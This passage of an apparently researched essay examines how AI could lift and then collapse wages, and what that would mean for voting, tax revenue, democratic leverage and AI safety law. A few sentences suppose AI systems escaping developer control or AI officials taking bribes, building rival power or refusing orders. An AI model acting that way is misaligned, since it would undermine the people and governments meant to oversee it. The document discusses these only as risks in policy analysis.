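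They then calculated how the election would have gone with fewer robots. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reports that 10% less exposure to robots would have given Michigan to Hillary Clinton, and that almost no growth in robots would have also given her Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. She would then have won the Electoral College by 278 to 260 instead of losing it by 306 to 232. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so many other small changes would have reversed the result too. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that robots decided the election, though it is better evidence that they affected how people voted.

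Western Europe shows a similar pattern over a longer period. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 14 countries between 1993 and 2016 and found that exposure to robots raised support for nationalist and radical-right parties. Left-wing parties did not gain support, and the mainstream left may have lost some. A later version of the research, described in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, covers 13 countries and also finds higher support for the radical right.

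Anelli and colleagues estimated each person's exposure to robots from age, sex, education and the jobs that similar people in the region held before robots were introduced. This measure counts as exposed both a father who lost his factory job and a son who never got one. More exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. Granulo and colleagues found similar attitudes among people who only expected AI to replace work, and this agreement makes their experiments more believable.

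Workers hurt by automation turned to parties that seldom promised redistribution. Anelli and colleagues think this happened because promises of compensation had lost credibility when governments had little money after the financial crisis, and because weaker unions no longer tied workers to the left. They also cite an experiment in which participants who had to plan layoffs chose to dismiss more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

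Hardly any of these voters were voting against robots. Parties blamed trade and immigration, and many workers accepted that explanation. A wage collapse caused by AI could similarly make voters very angry without producing organized opposition to AI.

### Votes during the AI boom

By the 2024 American election, AI had created more jobs than it had visibly destroyed, and the places with those jobs moved toward the Democrats, who held the White House. Antoniades and colleagues used millions of job advertisements to measure how much AI skills added to employers' competition for workers in each county. Where that measure was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. In Republican-leaning counties the gain was about 5 points, and it came mostly from moderates who thought the local economy was doing well.

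The effect looks too large for AI vacancies to have caused it. One standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points of a county's vacancies, or ten extra AI jobs in a county advertising 10,000. More likely, counties with more AI vacancies were prospering for several reasons. A single election also cannot show whether voters were rewarding the party in power or Democrats in particular. Antoniades and colleagues limit their claim to presidential races, so the next test is in 2028, when Republicans will be defending the White House.

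If voters reward whoever is in office while wages rise, politicians who say little about the later fall would benefit. Workers in exposed jobs may not press them to say more. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Western Europeans whose occupations are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay from it. They are less likely than others to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The ChatGPT experiment points the other way on social policy, but it surveyed a sample of users, while this study looks at workers by their actual occupations. People who expect to gain from AI have little reason to vote for insurance, even if they will need it later.

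### What Americans were angry about in 2026

Polls in early 2026 showed unease about AI in general. In a February Data for Progress poll, 48% of likely voters viewed AI favorably and 46% unfavorably, according to Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*. A spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found growing pessimism and support for regulation in both parties, stronger among Democrats. Questions this broad cannot distinguish fear of losing a job from other worries, such as a child using a chatbot.

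Proposed laws show the separate complaints more clearly. Andy Hall, the political economist who wrote the Free Systems essay, collected three years of AI bills from state legislatures. The bills focused on specific problems, above all children's safety and schools. Most of the bills about work would limit how employers use AI to monitor staff or decide whom to hire and fire. Republican legislators preferred to collect data on jobs and plan for training. Hall found no bill, state or federal, that responded to the mass displacement AI companies were warning about.

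Data centers drew the loudest opposition. Some politicians called for a moratorium on construction, and in May Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, said he would support "anything" that slowed it. Hall cites the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who attributes much of this movement to ordinary resistance to large buildings nearby. Neighbors can object to noise, new power lines or higher electricity bills without having any opinion about AI and jobs. Construction workers, who have gained from the boom, might oppose a moratorium even if they fear AI in general.

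A moratorium on data center construction won by people worried about power bills would slow AI as much as one won by displaced accountants. But it would be a poor guide to what displaced accountants will do, because the coalition behind it would break up if electricity prices fell or a company agreed to build its own power plant.

Many people who want political action on AI and jobs have so far done little to get it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not yet read any political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition. When given a link to a real petition on Change.org, about 3% of the whole sample signed it.

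The other participants read a statement by an invented politician. A pessimistic statement about machines and jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness to sign any petition by about three points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilization overall, and that this helps explain why parties say so little about it.

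### Whether the real backlash has started

Hall argues that Americans are anxious about AI but have not yet reached a "backlash", which he defines as concrete demands to punish or restrict the industry. In an open-ended Fox News poll in April 2026, no more than 1% named AI as the country's most important issue. The polling firm Blue Rose found that AI was the fastest-rising issue in January but still outside the top 20. Hall adds that voters in both parties favor regulation when the question is broad, but on economic issues Democrats want considerably more intervention than Republicans do.

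Hall guesses that a two-point rise in unemployment would set off a backlash if AI gets the blame. The guess draws on recent estimates, which suggest that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Hall thinks Trump would have lost the 2024 election with two points less of the vote. Those estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as the economy weakened, but in what Hall calls "jobless prosperity," the economy would be growing quickly and voters would be furious at being shut out of a boom.

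The anger would also spread well beyond people out of work. Hall draws on research by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who found that people judge the national economy by how others like them are doing. A nurse with a secure job may vote differently after two neighbors lose theirs and her daughter cannot find a first job. Hall expects such voters to ask for bans on AI in particular industries, a say for workers in decisions to automate, and far higher taxes than AI companies have proposed.

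Starting from its November 2026 level, unemployment would reach Hall's threshold at about 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's economists expect the same rate if AI progresses rapidly. By Hall's estimate, that would be enough to set off the backlash, even though the forecast seems reassuring about jobs.

Battiston and colleagues' results weaken one part of Hall's case, that the lack of radical bills is a sign voters are not demanding them. If nearly two thirds of people already wanted intervention in 2024, politicians may be holding back for their own reasons, and a candidate who found the right message could start a backlash without any rise in unemployment. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, think the conditions for a backlash already exist. In November 2023 they asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians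 how a company's use of AI would affect its profits, prices, workers and customers. The largest group, 37.5%, expected companies to gain while workers and consumers lost. Another 33.5% expected AI to improve workers' skills, and the rest expected little change or did not know.

The history of robots is evidence against both views, since robots raised unemployment without producing a story that blamed technology. Borwein and colleagues reply that AI threatens a wider range of workers, including well-paid ones, and that politicians have learned from the fight over trade how useful such a grievance can be. That is plausible, but they surveyed beliefs rather than campaigns. Opinion may also stay unsettled because experts disagree. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, so a candidate cannot easily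 tell voters who will lose out.

One reader of Hall's essay doubted that the unemployment would come. The reader argued that when nail guns made framing a house cheaper, builders took on more houses and more complicated ones. Most firms, in the reader's view, likewise have a backlog of projects they would start if labor cost less. This is the productivity effect again, and it holds as long as some of the extra work needs people.

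Hall's trigger has another weakness if wages rise before they fall. It depends on unemployment, but the weavers went on strike, marched and petitioned while their trade was still taking on workers.

### Professionals in the weavers' place

If AI cuts the pay of lawyers, programmers and accountants, they will have advantages the weavers lacked. They can vote, give money to candidates and hire lobbyists, and some of their professions control who may practice. A rule that a licensed lawyer must sign every contract, for example, would protect lawyers' fees even if AI wrote the contracts. Professionals are therefore likely to seek protection earlier than the weavers did, and to seek it through laws and licensing boards.

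Their votes are not always in places where they could change an election. Muro and colleagues found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and that these 62 hold three quarters of the hundred counties' population. Many are in states such as California and Massachusetts, where a few more angry Democrats would not change a presidential result. But Arizona and Georgia, which both parties can win, are among the 15 most exposed states. Exposure ranges only from about 10% of work in the least exposed states to 17% in the most.

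The people most exposed to AI have not been the most afraid of it. In Borwein and colleagues' survey, those who expected AI to replace workers were more often rural, and in the United States they were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020 than those who were optimistic about AI. The optimists were more often urban graduates. A fall in professional pay would probably change the graduates' minds, and the two groups might then share a grievance but still disagree about the remedy. Those who expected replacement favored taxing AI, regulating it and cutting immigration, while the optimists preferred education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues note that educated workers tend to hold liberal views, so blaming immigrants may persuade them less. They could direct their anger at AI companies more directly than factory workers did at robot makers.

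Professionals also have a lot of status to lose. Another reader of Hall's essay suggested that losing status might hurt knowledge workers more than losing income. *What is Work For?* gives this some support, since it finds that workers who value status or community in a job worry more about AI taking their own job than those who work mainly for the money. The weavers of Bolton lost status as well as pay. If the J-curve theory is right, losing such high status is especially dangerous for political stability.

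Professional organizations may not help the people who lose most. So far AI has hurt beginners who never got an office job, while established staff have kept theirs. A bar association represents qualified lawyers, who could protect themselves by admitting fewer new ones, as craft unions in the 1830s kept weavers out of their trades. Older professionals may also own shares that rise as AI companies prosper, which would divide them further from their juniors. Graduates shut out of these careers would have votes but, like the weavers, no profession to speak for them.

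## What a late collapse in wages would do to governments' control of AI risks

If AI cut professionals' pay late in the transition, they would start to complain only when AI could already do most of what people can. The owners of AI would grow rich in the same years. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per worker, owners' share of all income rises from about a sixth when wages peak to more than nine tenths once wages have fallen back to their starting level.

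If wages collapsed late in the transition, voters would demand action when AI was hardest to supervise and its owners were best able to resist. No government has yet been in that position, so the evidence comes from tax records, states that depend on oil revenue, a few recent laws, and theory.

### An early loss and a late one

Suppose pay ends up 30% lower after ten years in two countries. In one, it falls by 3.5% every year. In the other, it rises by 3% a year for eight years and then drops by 45% in two. If both countries vote every two years, people in the first vote five times after a pay cut, and politicians can try a remedy, see it fail and try another. People in the second vote four times after a raise and only once after pay starts to fall. In those first four elections, they may reward whoever is in office, as American counties with many AI jobs seem to have done in 2024.

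Rules on AI also take time to work. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month that the audits start in 2028, about eighteen months after the signing. If the second country passed the same law on the day pay began to fall, three quarters of the collapse would have happened before the first audit.

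Governments can put off acting on a slow loss of wages for decades, as Parliament did with the handloom weavers. A sudden loss that hits most voters would get attention at once, but governments would be less prepared for it. They would also be learning to regulate AI on the most capable systems. A regulator who misjudges an AI that drafts contracts can easily correct the error, but an AI that can do most scientific research might help somebody make a weapon before the regulator corrects the mistake.

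Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect a pattern between these two in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series on what AGI would do to governments' incentives. They predict that firms will first stop hiring beginners, then wait for a recession or a bad quarter to dismiss the junior staff they no longer need, and then do the same one layer higher with each better generation of AI. Each wave would hit a minority suddenly while many of those above them were still gaining, so most voters might have no reason to act until the waves reached middle management. Only the first step has data behind it so far, in the falling number of young people in American office jobs exposed to AI. Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions and skeptical managers could slow the sequence.

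If losses arrived in waves, a government would at least have some warning, but it would have to act on behalf of beginners and call center staff while the average wage was still rising.

### How much tax comes from pay

In fiscal 2025, income and payroll taxes made up $4.4 trillion of the US government's $5.2 trillion in receipts, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) puts their share at 86% for the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Those shares overstate the dependence on wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. The tax that employers withhold is a better measure. It made up 67% of receipts between October and April, or $2.23 trillion of $3.32 trillion, according to the CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Dorrell gives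 the same share for employment taxes in 2024.

Most other rich countries depend on pay somewhat less, partly because they also have a value added tax. The members of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, raised on average 23.7% of their tax from personal income, 25.5% from social security contributions and 11.9% from companies in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). An OECD (2025) study of 29 members found that pay from employment was the largest source of personal income tax in every one, and that income from capital supplied less than 5% in ten. If employment supplies 70% of income tax, which is typical, pay directly provides about 42% of the average member's tax revenue through income tax and social security contributions. The share is probably growing, since another OECD (2025) release reports that governments raised effective tax rates on labor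 in 2024.

Taxes on pay would be hard to replace. If American pay and the tax withheld from it both fell by half, the government would lose about $1.1 trillion over the same seven months. Companies paid $197 billion in income tax in that time, so they would have to pay nearly seven times as much to fill the gap. Corporate tax revenue has recently been falling instead. It fell by 15% in fiscal 2025, partly because a law passed that July let companies take larger deductions for certain investments, and it was 23% lower in the seven months to April 2026 than a year earlier. Years of heavy investment in AI do not automatically bring in more tax from the companies that invest.

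After a collapse, though, profits would be far higher than they are now. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens to budgets when income moves from workers to owners. It models the European Union, where governments take 37.0% of labor income and 19.6% of capital income. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percentage points of the tasks in private firms and 2.5 points in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output grows by 12% and wages by nearly 3%, but the deficit still widens by 0.87% of output if governments provide as many extra services as people want.

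Nearly all of the damage to the budget comes from taxing owners at a lower rate than workers. About 4.5% of national income moves from workers to owners, whose tax rate is 17.4 points lower, which reduces tax revenue by about 0.79% of output. The extra cost of public services adds less than a tenth of a point. If governments held services at their old level, the deficit would shrink by 1.54% of output. The effect of automation on the budget therefore depends mostly on the level of services voters ask for.

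Bastani and colleagues study a boom in which wages keep rising, but the same arithmetic can give a rough estimate of tax revenue after a collapse. Suppose labor's share of income in the European Union fell from 52% to 10% and tax rates stayed the same. Taxes on labor and capital would together drop from about 29% of output to about 21%, a loss of a quarter. Revenue would return to its earlier level once the economy had grown by a third. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output grows by 18% a year after full automation. At that rate, the shortfall would last about two years, provided the government could collect the tax from owners of capital.

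That condition would be hardest to meet in countries that buy their AI from abroad. When foreigners own the new capital, Bastani and colleagues find that the deficit grows even if the government holds services fixed, because the income leaves the country before anyone there can spend it. Raising the tax on capital can also reduce household income. Dorrell cites International Monetary Fund researchers who modeled a 15% tax on capital income in Britain and found that households would lose more than twice as much income as the government collected.

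Supervising AI would cost very little compared with these sums. An inspectorate with a budget of $1 billion a year would use about 0.02% of the US government's 2025 receipts, or 0.04% if receipts halved. A collapse in wage taxes would not by itself make a government too poor to inspect AI developers, but it would make owners of capital much more important as taxpayers. In the European example, their share of the two taxes rises from a third to more than four fifths.

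### Whether a state still needs its citizens

Governments pay attention to people partly because of elections, but also because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and obey most laws without force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states serving their citizens' interests, and that AI could remove it. The paper cites Charles Tilly, who thought that states became more responsive because they needed soldiers and taxpayers. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, a government would have little reason to worry about strikes, or about the poor education of people whose skills it no longer used.

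The loss of influence might be hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people's influence shrinks while they stay comfortable, the economy grows quickly and elections go on. They illustrate the economic side with a wage path modeled on Korinek and Suh's, in which pay rises before it collapses.

Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* rely on a comparison with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or another resource instead of from taxing their citizens. Such a government has little financial reason to build schools, because it does not need educated taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect, because oil states still need people to pump the oil, and AI would eventually do that work too.

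The record of oil states is more mixed than this argument implies. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study welfare in oil-rich countries. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept one ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. A 2026 paper that proposes taxing AI use, also titled *Position*, describes most citizens of Oman as living in abject poverty, which is hard to believe of a country with so few child deaths.

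Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by whether rulers feel threatened enough to share more of the money rather than keep it. If they are right, AI income would harm citizens most where they had no way to threaten the government. After a collapse in wages, the main threat they would have left is the vote. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its people have done well even though the government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil.

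Several critics trust elections to protect people for this reason. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* predicts that competition for votes will push American politicians to share whatever wealth AI creates, if the country's basic democratic institutions survive. It describes a much greater danger in poor countries that depend on raw material exports, where whoever controls the government could keep all the income.

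*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to trust that voters will control AI companies richer than any firm today, because democracies already coexist with great inequality of wealth and influence. But voters in rich democracies have also won large public spending on pensions, schools and health care, so the criticism is more convincing about rules on ownership than about redistribution.

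If redistribution left most people living on state payments, Kulveit and colleagues point out, the state would also have economic power over them, whereas taxpayers once had some over the state. A government might hesitate to cut off millions of voters, but it could use the payments to put pressure on a few thousand protesters.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios on different grounds, noting that they tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or voters stopped it, while humans still did a fifth of tasks, governments would still need workers and strikes would still do damage.

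If citizens lost bargaining power when wages collapsed, some AI safety rules would weaken more than others. Rulers are as exposed as anyone else to an AI system that escapes its developers' control, or to a disease made with the help of AI, so even a government that ignored its citizens would have selfish reasons to prevent such disasters. It would have much less reason to protect people from harms that its rulers do not share, such as surveillance, manipulation or an unfair refusal of benefits.

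Voters also need to know enough about how the country works to judge their government, and many people learn this at work. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models an economy with broad and narrow jobs. People in broad jobs understand more about public policy, which helps voters hold officials to account. If AI saves slightly more labor in broad jobs, firms automate those first. Firms gain very little from this, but the public's understanding falls much more. This is a model's result and nobody has measured the effect, but such a loss could begin while wages were still rising.

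### Soldiers, officials and machines

The British government needed thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and depended on them to obey. Kulveit and colleagues describe two protections that come from such dependence. A government cannot treat people too badly if its soldiers come from among them, and a soldier or official can refuse an order. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both protections, and a state that could predict and prevent protests might never have to face a crowd.

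British history suggests that people cannot rely on soldiers to refuse orders to attack them, since the troops at Peterloo and Chatterton obeyed. But when soldiers do refuse, they can bring down a government. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators joined them instead, and the tsar's government fell within days. A government that needed only a few hundred loyal technicians would face much less risk of this.

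*Gradual Disempowerment* supports this with reasoning but does not measure how much easier AI makes repression. It also mentions that the danger is limited by whether the government can control its AI officials. Without that control, they might take bribes, build rival centers of power or object on principle. A ruler who is unsure whether AI will follow orders takes a risk by arming it, and so has a strong motive to pay for research into making AI obey, which is also a large part of AI safety research. AI that reliably obeyed its operator would cause fewer accidents but would also be more effective at policing people.

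An economic crisis could let governments act faster. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which analyzes how AI shifts power between states, companies and citizens, observes that states have often used emergencies, including economic shocks, to take powers that bypass democratic checks. During a wage collapse, a government could use such powers to shut down a dangerous data center within hours, but it could also use them against protesters.

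### What kind of law follows from anger

By December 2026 three American states had passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI, and two members of Congress had proposed a much stricter federal law. In November 2026 the payments news site The Paypers summarized the state laws, and the magazine Reason described the federal bill.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
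| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
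| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not passed | Bans superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pauses advanced development and creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Fear of accidents and misuse shaped the state laws far more than fear for jobs did. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Job losses caused by AI would not meet that definition, however many there were. A few weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited how employers use software to discipline and dismiss staff. The New York and Illinois laws are also about safety frameworks and incidents, and layoffs don't count as incidents.

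Two fears probably drove the federal bill: that people will lose control of AI, and that they will lose their jobs to it. The bill's ban on superintelligence addresses the first. One of its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders, had spent the previous year warning about the second, and published a report in October 2025 estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The state laws, which legislators passed while unemployment was low, show no such mix of motives.

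The state laws are modest but workable. A government can check whether a company published a document or reported an incident on time, and an auditor can check whether the company did what it promised in the document. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to enforce, because somebody has to define the precursor traits, test systems for them and find developers who hide their work. Reason argued that the bill's definitions would make criminals of people who build AI that already exists. Greg Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House, said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. The bill's critics and its sponsor had thus begun to move toward a rule that inspectors might be able to enforce, though with difficulty.

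Anger about jobs has so far led to demands for bans on automation rather than for controls on dangerous AI. Dorrell recalls that striking American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and trucks at ports, and that Senator Josh Hawley called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. Such bans could protect drivers and crane operators for years, and Congress might think that by passing enough of them it had dealt with AI. But the government would still need to find out whether a new model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack.

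The dockworkers settled for protection against fully automated equipment, a more precise rule than the one they had asked for. They got it because ports needed them and both sides had to compromise. After a late collapse in wages, strikes would give workers no bargaining power, and a crude campaign demand would either become law unchanged or fail.

A crude law could still reduce some risks. A moratorium on data centers, for example, would give inspectors more time, but it would also push construction to other countries, where those inspectors have no authority. A badly written law would do the most harm if it satisfied the public's demand for action without covering the most dangerous systems.

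### Income from AI and fear of rivals

A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would lose money every time it delayed a release. The US government faced a similar conflict with oil. Until 2010 one agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected royalties from offshore drilling and enforced safety on the rigs. That year the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers and causing a huge oil spill, and the government split up the agency because its two jobs conflicted. Royalties were a small part of federal income, but taxes on AI could become most of it, and then reorganizing agencies would not remove the conflict.

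California is a partial counterexample. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, and the state had more to lose than any other when it passed the first of these laws. But Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the law he signed relies mainly on disclosure. Companies that bring a state jobs and taxes can help to weaken a law even if they cannot stop it.

Competition between countries has a similar effect in theory. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that keep people in charge of defense, regulation and economic planning to fall behind states that hand more of it to AI. Drago and Laine apply the argument to taxes: a country that taxed its AI companies to support its people could lose ground to one that did not. Ricardo had used the argument about competition between countries against the Stockport weavers in 1823. Rivalry with China already affects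 American policy. In 2024 a congressional commission's top recommendation was a government program to build AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Parliament still passed the Factory Act ten years later, so fear of foreign competition does not always prevent regulation. Rivalry can also make a government more intrusive. A government that sees AI as a military asset will want to know what its developers have built, protect it from foreign spies and make sure it follows orders. The government would then know more about AI but be less willing to delay anything.

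A late collapse would strengthen both pressures, because by then AI would bring in most government revenue and matter most to military power. An early collapse would come while the government still relied on taxing wages and had less to fear from a few months' delay. This is conjecture, but it follows from the tax arithmetic and does not assume that politicians are corrupt.

### What boom years and anger could build

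The case for optimism is that if wages rise for eight or ten years before they collapse, governments have that long to hire experts, test their rules and learn from small accidents. California went from a vetoed AI bill to a working law in about sixteen months, without a wage collapse to force it. Tax revenue would also grow while wages rose. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, the European Union could provide 7.3% more public services without widening its deficit.

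However, people would want 11.3% more, so governments would feel short of money even in a boom. The United States would also enter the boom with heavy commitments. In fiscal 2025 it ran a deficit of 5.9% of GDP, paid more than $1 trillion in interest, and spent 8% more than the year before on its three largest benefit programs, according to the CBO. An AI inspectorate is cheap enough to fund anyway, so a shortage of money is a smaller obstacle than a lack of attention. The main difficulty, which worries Leicht, is that people who prepare for a collapse look foolish until it comes.

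Anger could then create the pressure for strict AI laws that was missing during the boom. AI companies can lobby against such laws far more easily when most voters are indifferent than when most have lost income to them. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors during decades of unrest, and the American government reformed the regulation of drilling within weeks of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Income that had moved to a handful of companies would also be easy for governments to find. Many oil states nationalized their oil industries and know in detail how much their wells produce. A state that depended on AI for its income might likewise take direct control of the largest developers. It would then know more about their systems than any inspector does now, but its citizens would benefit only if they could still control the state.

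Public anger over falling wages would strengthen AI regulation faster if a working agency already existed. An agency with forty trained inspectors can hire four hundred more and give them experienced supervisors. An agency that exists only on paper has to find its first experts during a crisis, when AI companies will be trying to hire the same people. If wages peaked in 2034, for example, auditors in Illinois would have completed six annual rounds of audits by then. They would know which companies' reports to trust, and legislators could use what they had learned to write stricter limits within months of the first fall in pay.

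## What could be arranged while wages are still rising

People can insure one another cheaply only while nobody knows who will need the money. Suppose ten accountants earn $80,000 each and expect AI to halve the pay of three of them, but cannot tell which three. They could agree that the seven who keep their full pay will cover half of the others' losses. Each of the three would then receive $20,000 a year, and each of the seven would pay about $8,600. Before anyone knows who will lose pay, the agreement costs each accountant nothing on average and considerably reduces their risk, so a cautious person would sign. Once the three are known, the other seven would save money by cancelling the agreement, and they would have enough votes to do it.

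During a boom the accountants may not think they need a deal. The handloom weavers asked for a legal minimum rate only after rates had started to fall, and Western Europeans in occupations exposed to AI tend to expect better pay from it. A deal signed during the boom also has to hold after it ends. Hall's Free Systems essay draws on the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who called this the problem of credible commitment: governments need institutions, built in calm times, that will bind them in turbulent ones. A late collapse makes commitment harder, because by then the workers owed the money would have lost their bargaining power and the companies that owed it would have grown far richer.

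If nearly everybody's pay falls, workers can't insure one another, because too few are spared to compensate the rest. The gains go to owners of capital, so insurance against a general collapse in wages has to draw on capital income.

Hall thinks politics reacts to shocks rather than preparing for them, and claims that no major American economic policy of the modern era came before the disruption it addressed. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from rivals who promised more. But in 1970 Congress created Extended Benefits, which lengthens unemployment insurance whenever unemployment in a state is high. Governments can evidently legislate in advance for a kind of crisis they have already seen, but they have not yet seen wages collapse late in an AI transition.

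### Payments that switch themselves on

A trigger is a rule that starts a payment or a tax when an official statistic crosses a set level. It is useful when people disagree about whether wages will collapse, because those who expect no collapse give up nothing unless they turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's version, as described by Quartz, would start income support, wage insurance and cash payments once measures of job losses from AI passed defined limits, and wind them down as the labor market recovered. Hall suggests that AI companies could commit to sharing profits only if unemployment reached a certain level.

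Anthropic (2026) based its US economic policy framework on the unemployment rate, with one set of measures for about 5%, another for about 10% and a third for rates above any historical peak. It chose unemployment because the public understands it and statisticians measure it regularly. It acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay erodes, so it also wants governments to watch wages and the labor share. Those secondary signals matter more if wages rise and then fall. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed while their trade was still growing, so an unemployment trigger would have missed them.

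The labor share would give earlier warning than wages. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per worker, it has fallen from almost 100% to 84% by the time wages peak. But it can also give false alarms, as the American labor share fell for about thirty years without a collapse in pay. The average wage can fail to give a warning because it leaves out people who have no job.

Measuring total pay per working-age adult would avoid most of these errors. If 80 of 100 adults work for an average of $60,000, pay per adult is $48,000. If ten of those workers then lose their jobs and the average wage among the rest rises to $64,000, the average wage has risen by 7% but pay per adult has fallen by 7%. A government could start payments when pay per adult, adjusted for prices, has fallen for two quarters in a row.

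Even a good trigger would lag behind a fast collapse in pay. A 45% drop over two years is about 7% a quarter. If the trigger required two quarters of decline and the figures took another quarter to publish, pay would fall by a fifth before any money went out. Passing a law would still take much longer. Extended Benefits is an example of a badly set trigger. According to Anthropic, it can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it.

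Governments could pay for triggered benefits with triggered tax increases. At the European tax rates used earlier, they collect about 29% of output when labor's share is 52%. To keep collecting 29%, they would need to raise the tax rate on capital from 19.6% to 23% if labor's share fell to 40%, and to 28% if it fell to 10%. A formula could make these modest increases automatic, but they would only replace lost revenue, and income support for most of the population would cost far more.

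The main objection to a trigger is that it is an ordinary law, so a legislature can raise the threshold the week before it is reached. Owners who see a tax increase coming can also move their investments beforehand. A trigger would probably make a broken promise more obvious without preventing it.

Programs that help workers regardless of why they lost their jobs would avoid disputes about cause. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for Americans who lose jobs to foreign trade, requires the Department of Labor to certify that trade was to blame, and the department has turned down many petitions. Proving that AI was to blame would be harder still, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. For this reason, The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* rejects a similar program for programmers. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI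 keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* likewise asks Congress to expand programs that help all workers, whether or not they can show that AI took their job.

### Topping up the pay of displaced workers

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and then take a lower-paid one. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could receive up to half of the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 could get up to $5,000 a year. Younger workers could get training and longer unemployment benefits, but no wage insurance.

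Nobody has run a randomized trial of the program, so the best American evidence comes from its age limit of 50. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work, so the researchers subtracted the gap at age 50 among workers whose petitions the Department of Labor had denied.

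Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference was gone after four. In those four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who averaged $68,630. Nearly all of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible workers did not switch industries more often or find better jobs. The government gained money overall because it paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

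Other results for wage insurance are weaker. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), which used data from Virginia alone, found that wage insurance raised employment in the short run but might do no better than training in the long run. A randomized trial in five Canadian cities covered 75% of workers' lost wages for two years. It had modest effects, and few people claimed the money, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In the American program, more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than that. A German scheme that made people apply before they started the new job also had few takers. The rules for claiming seem to matter about as much as the size of the payment.

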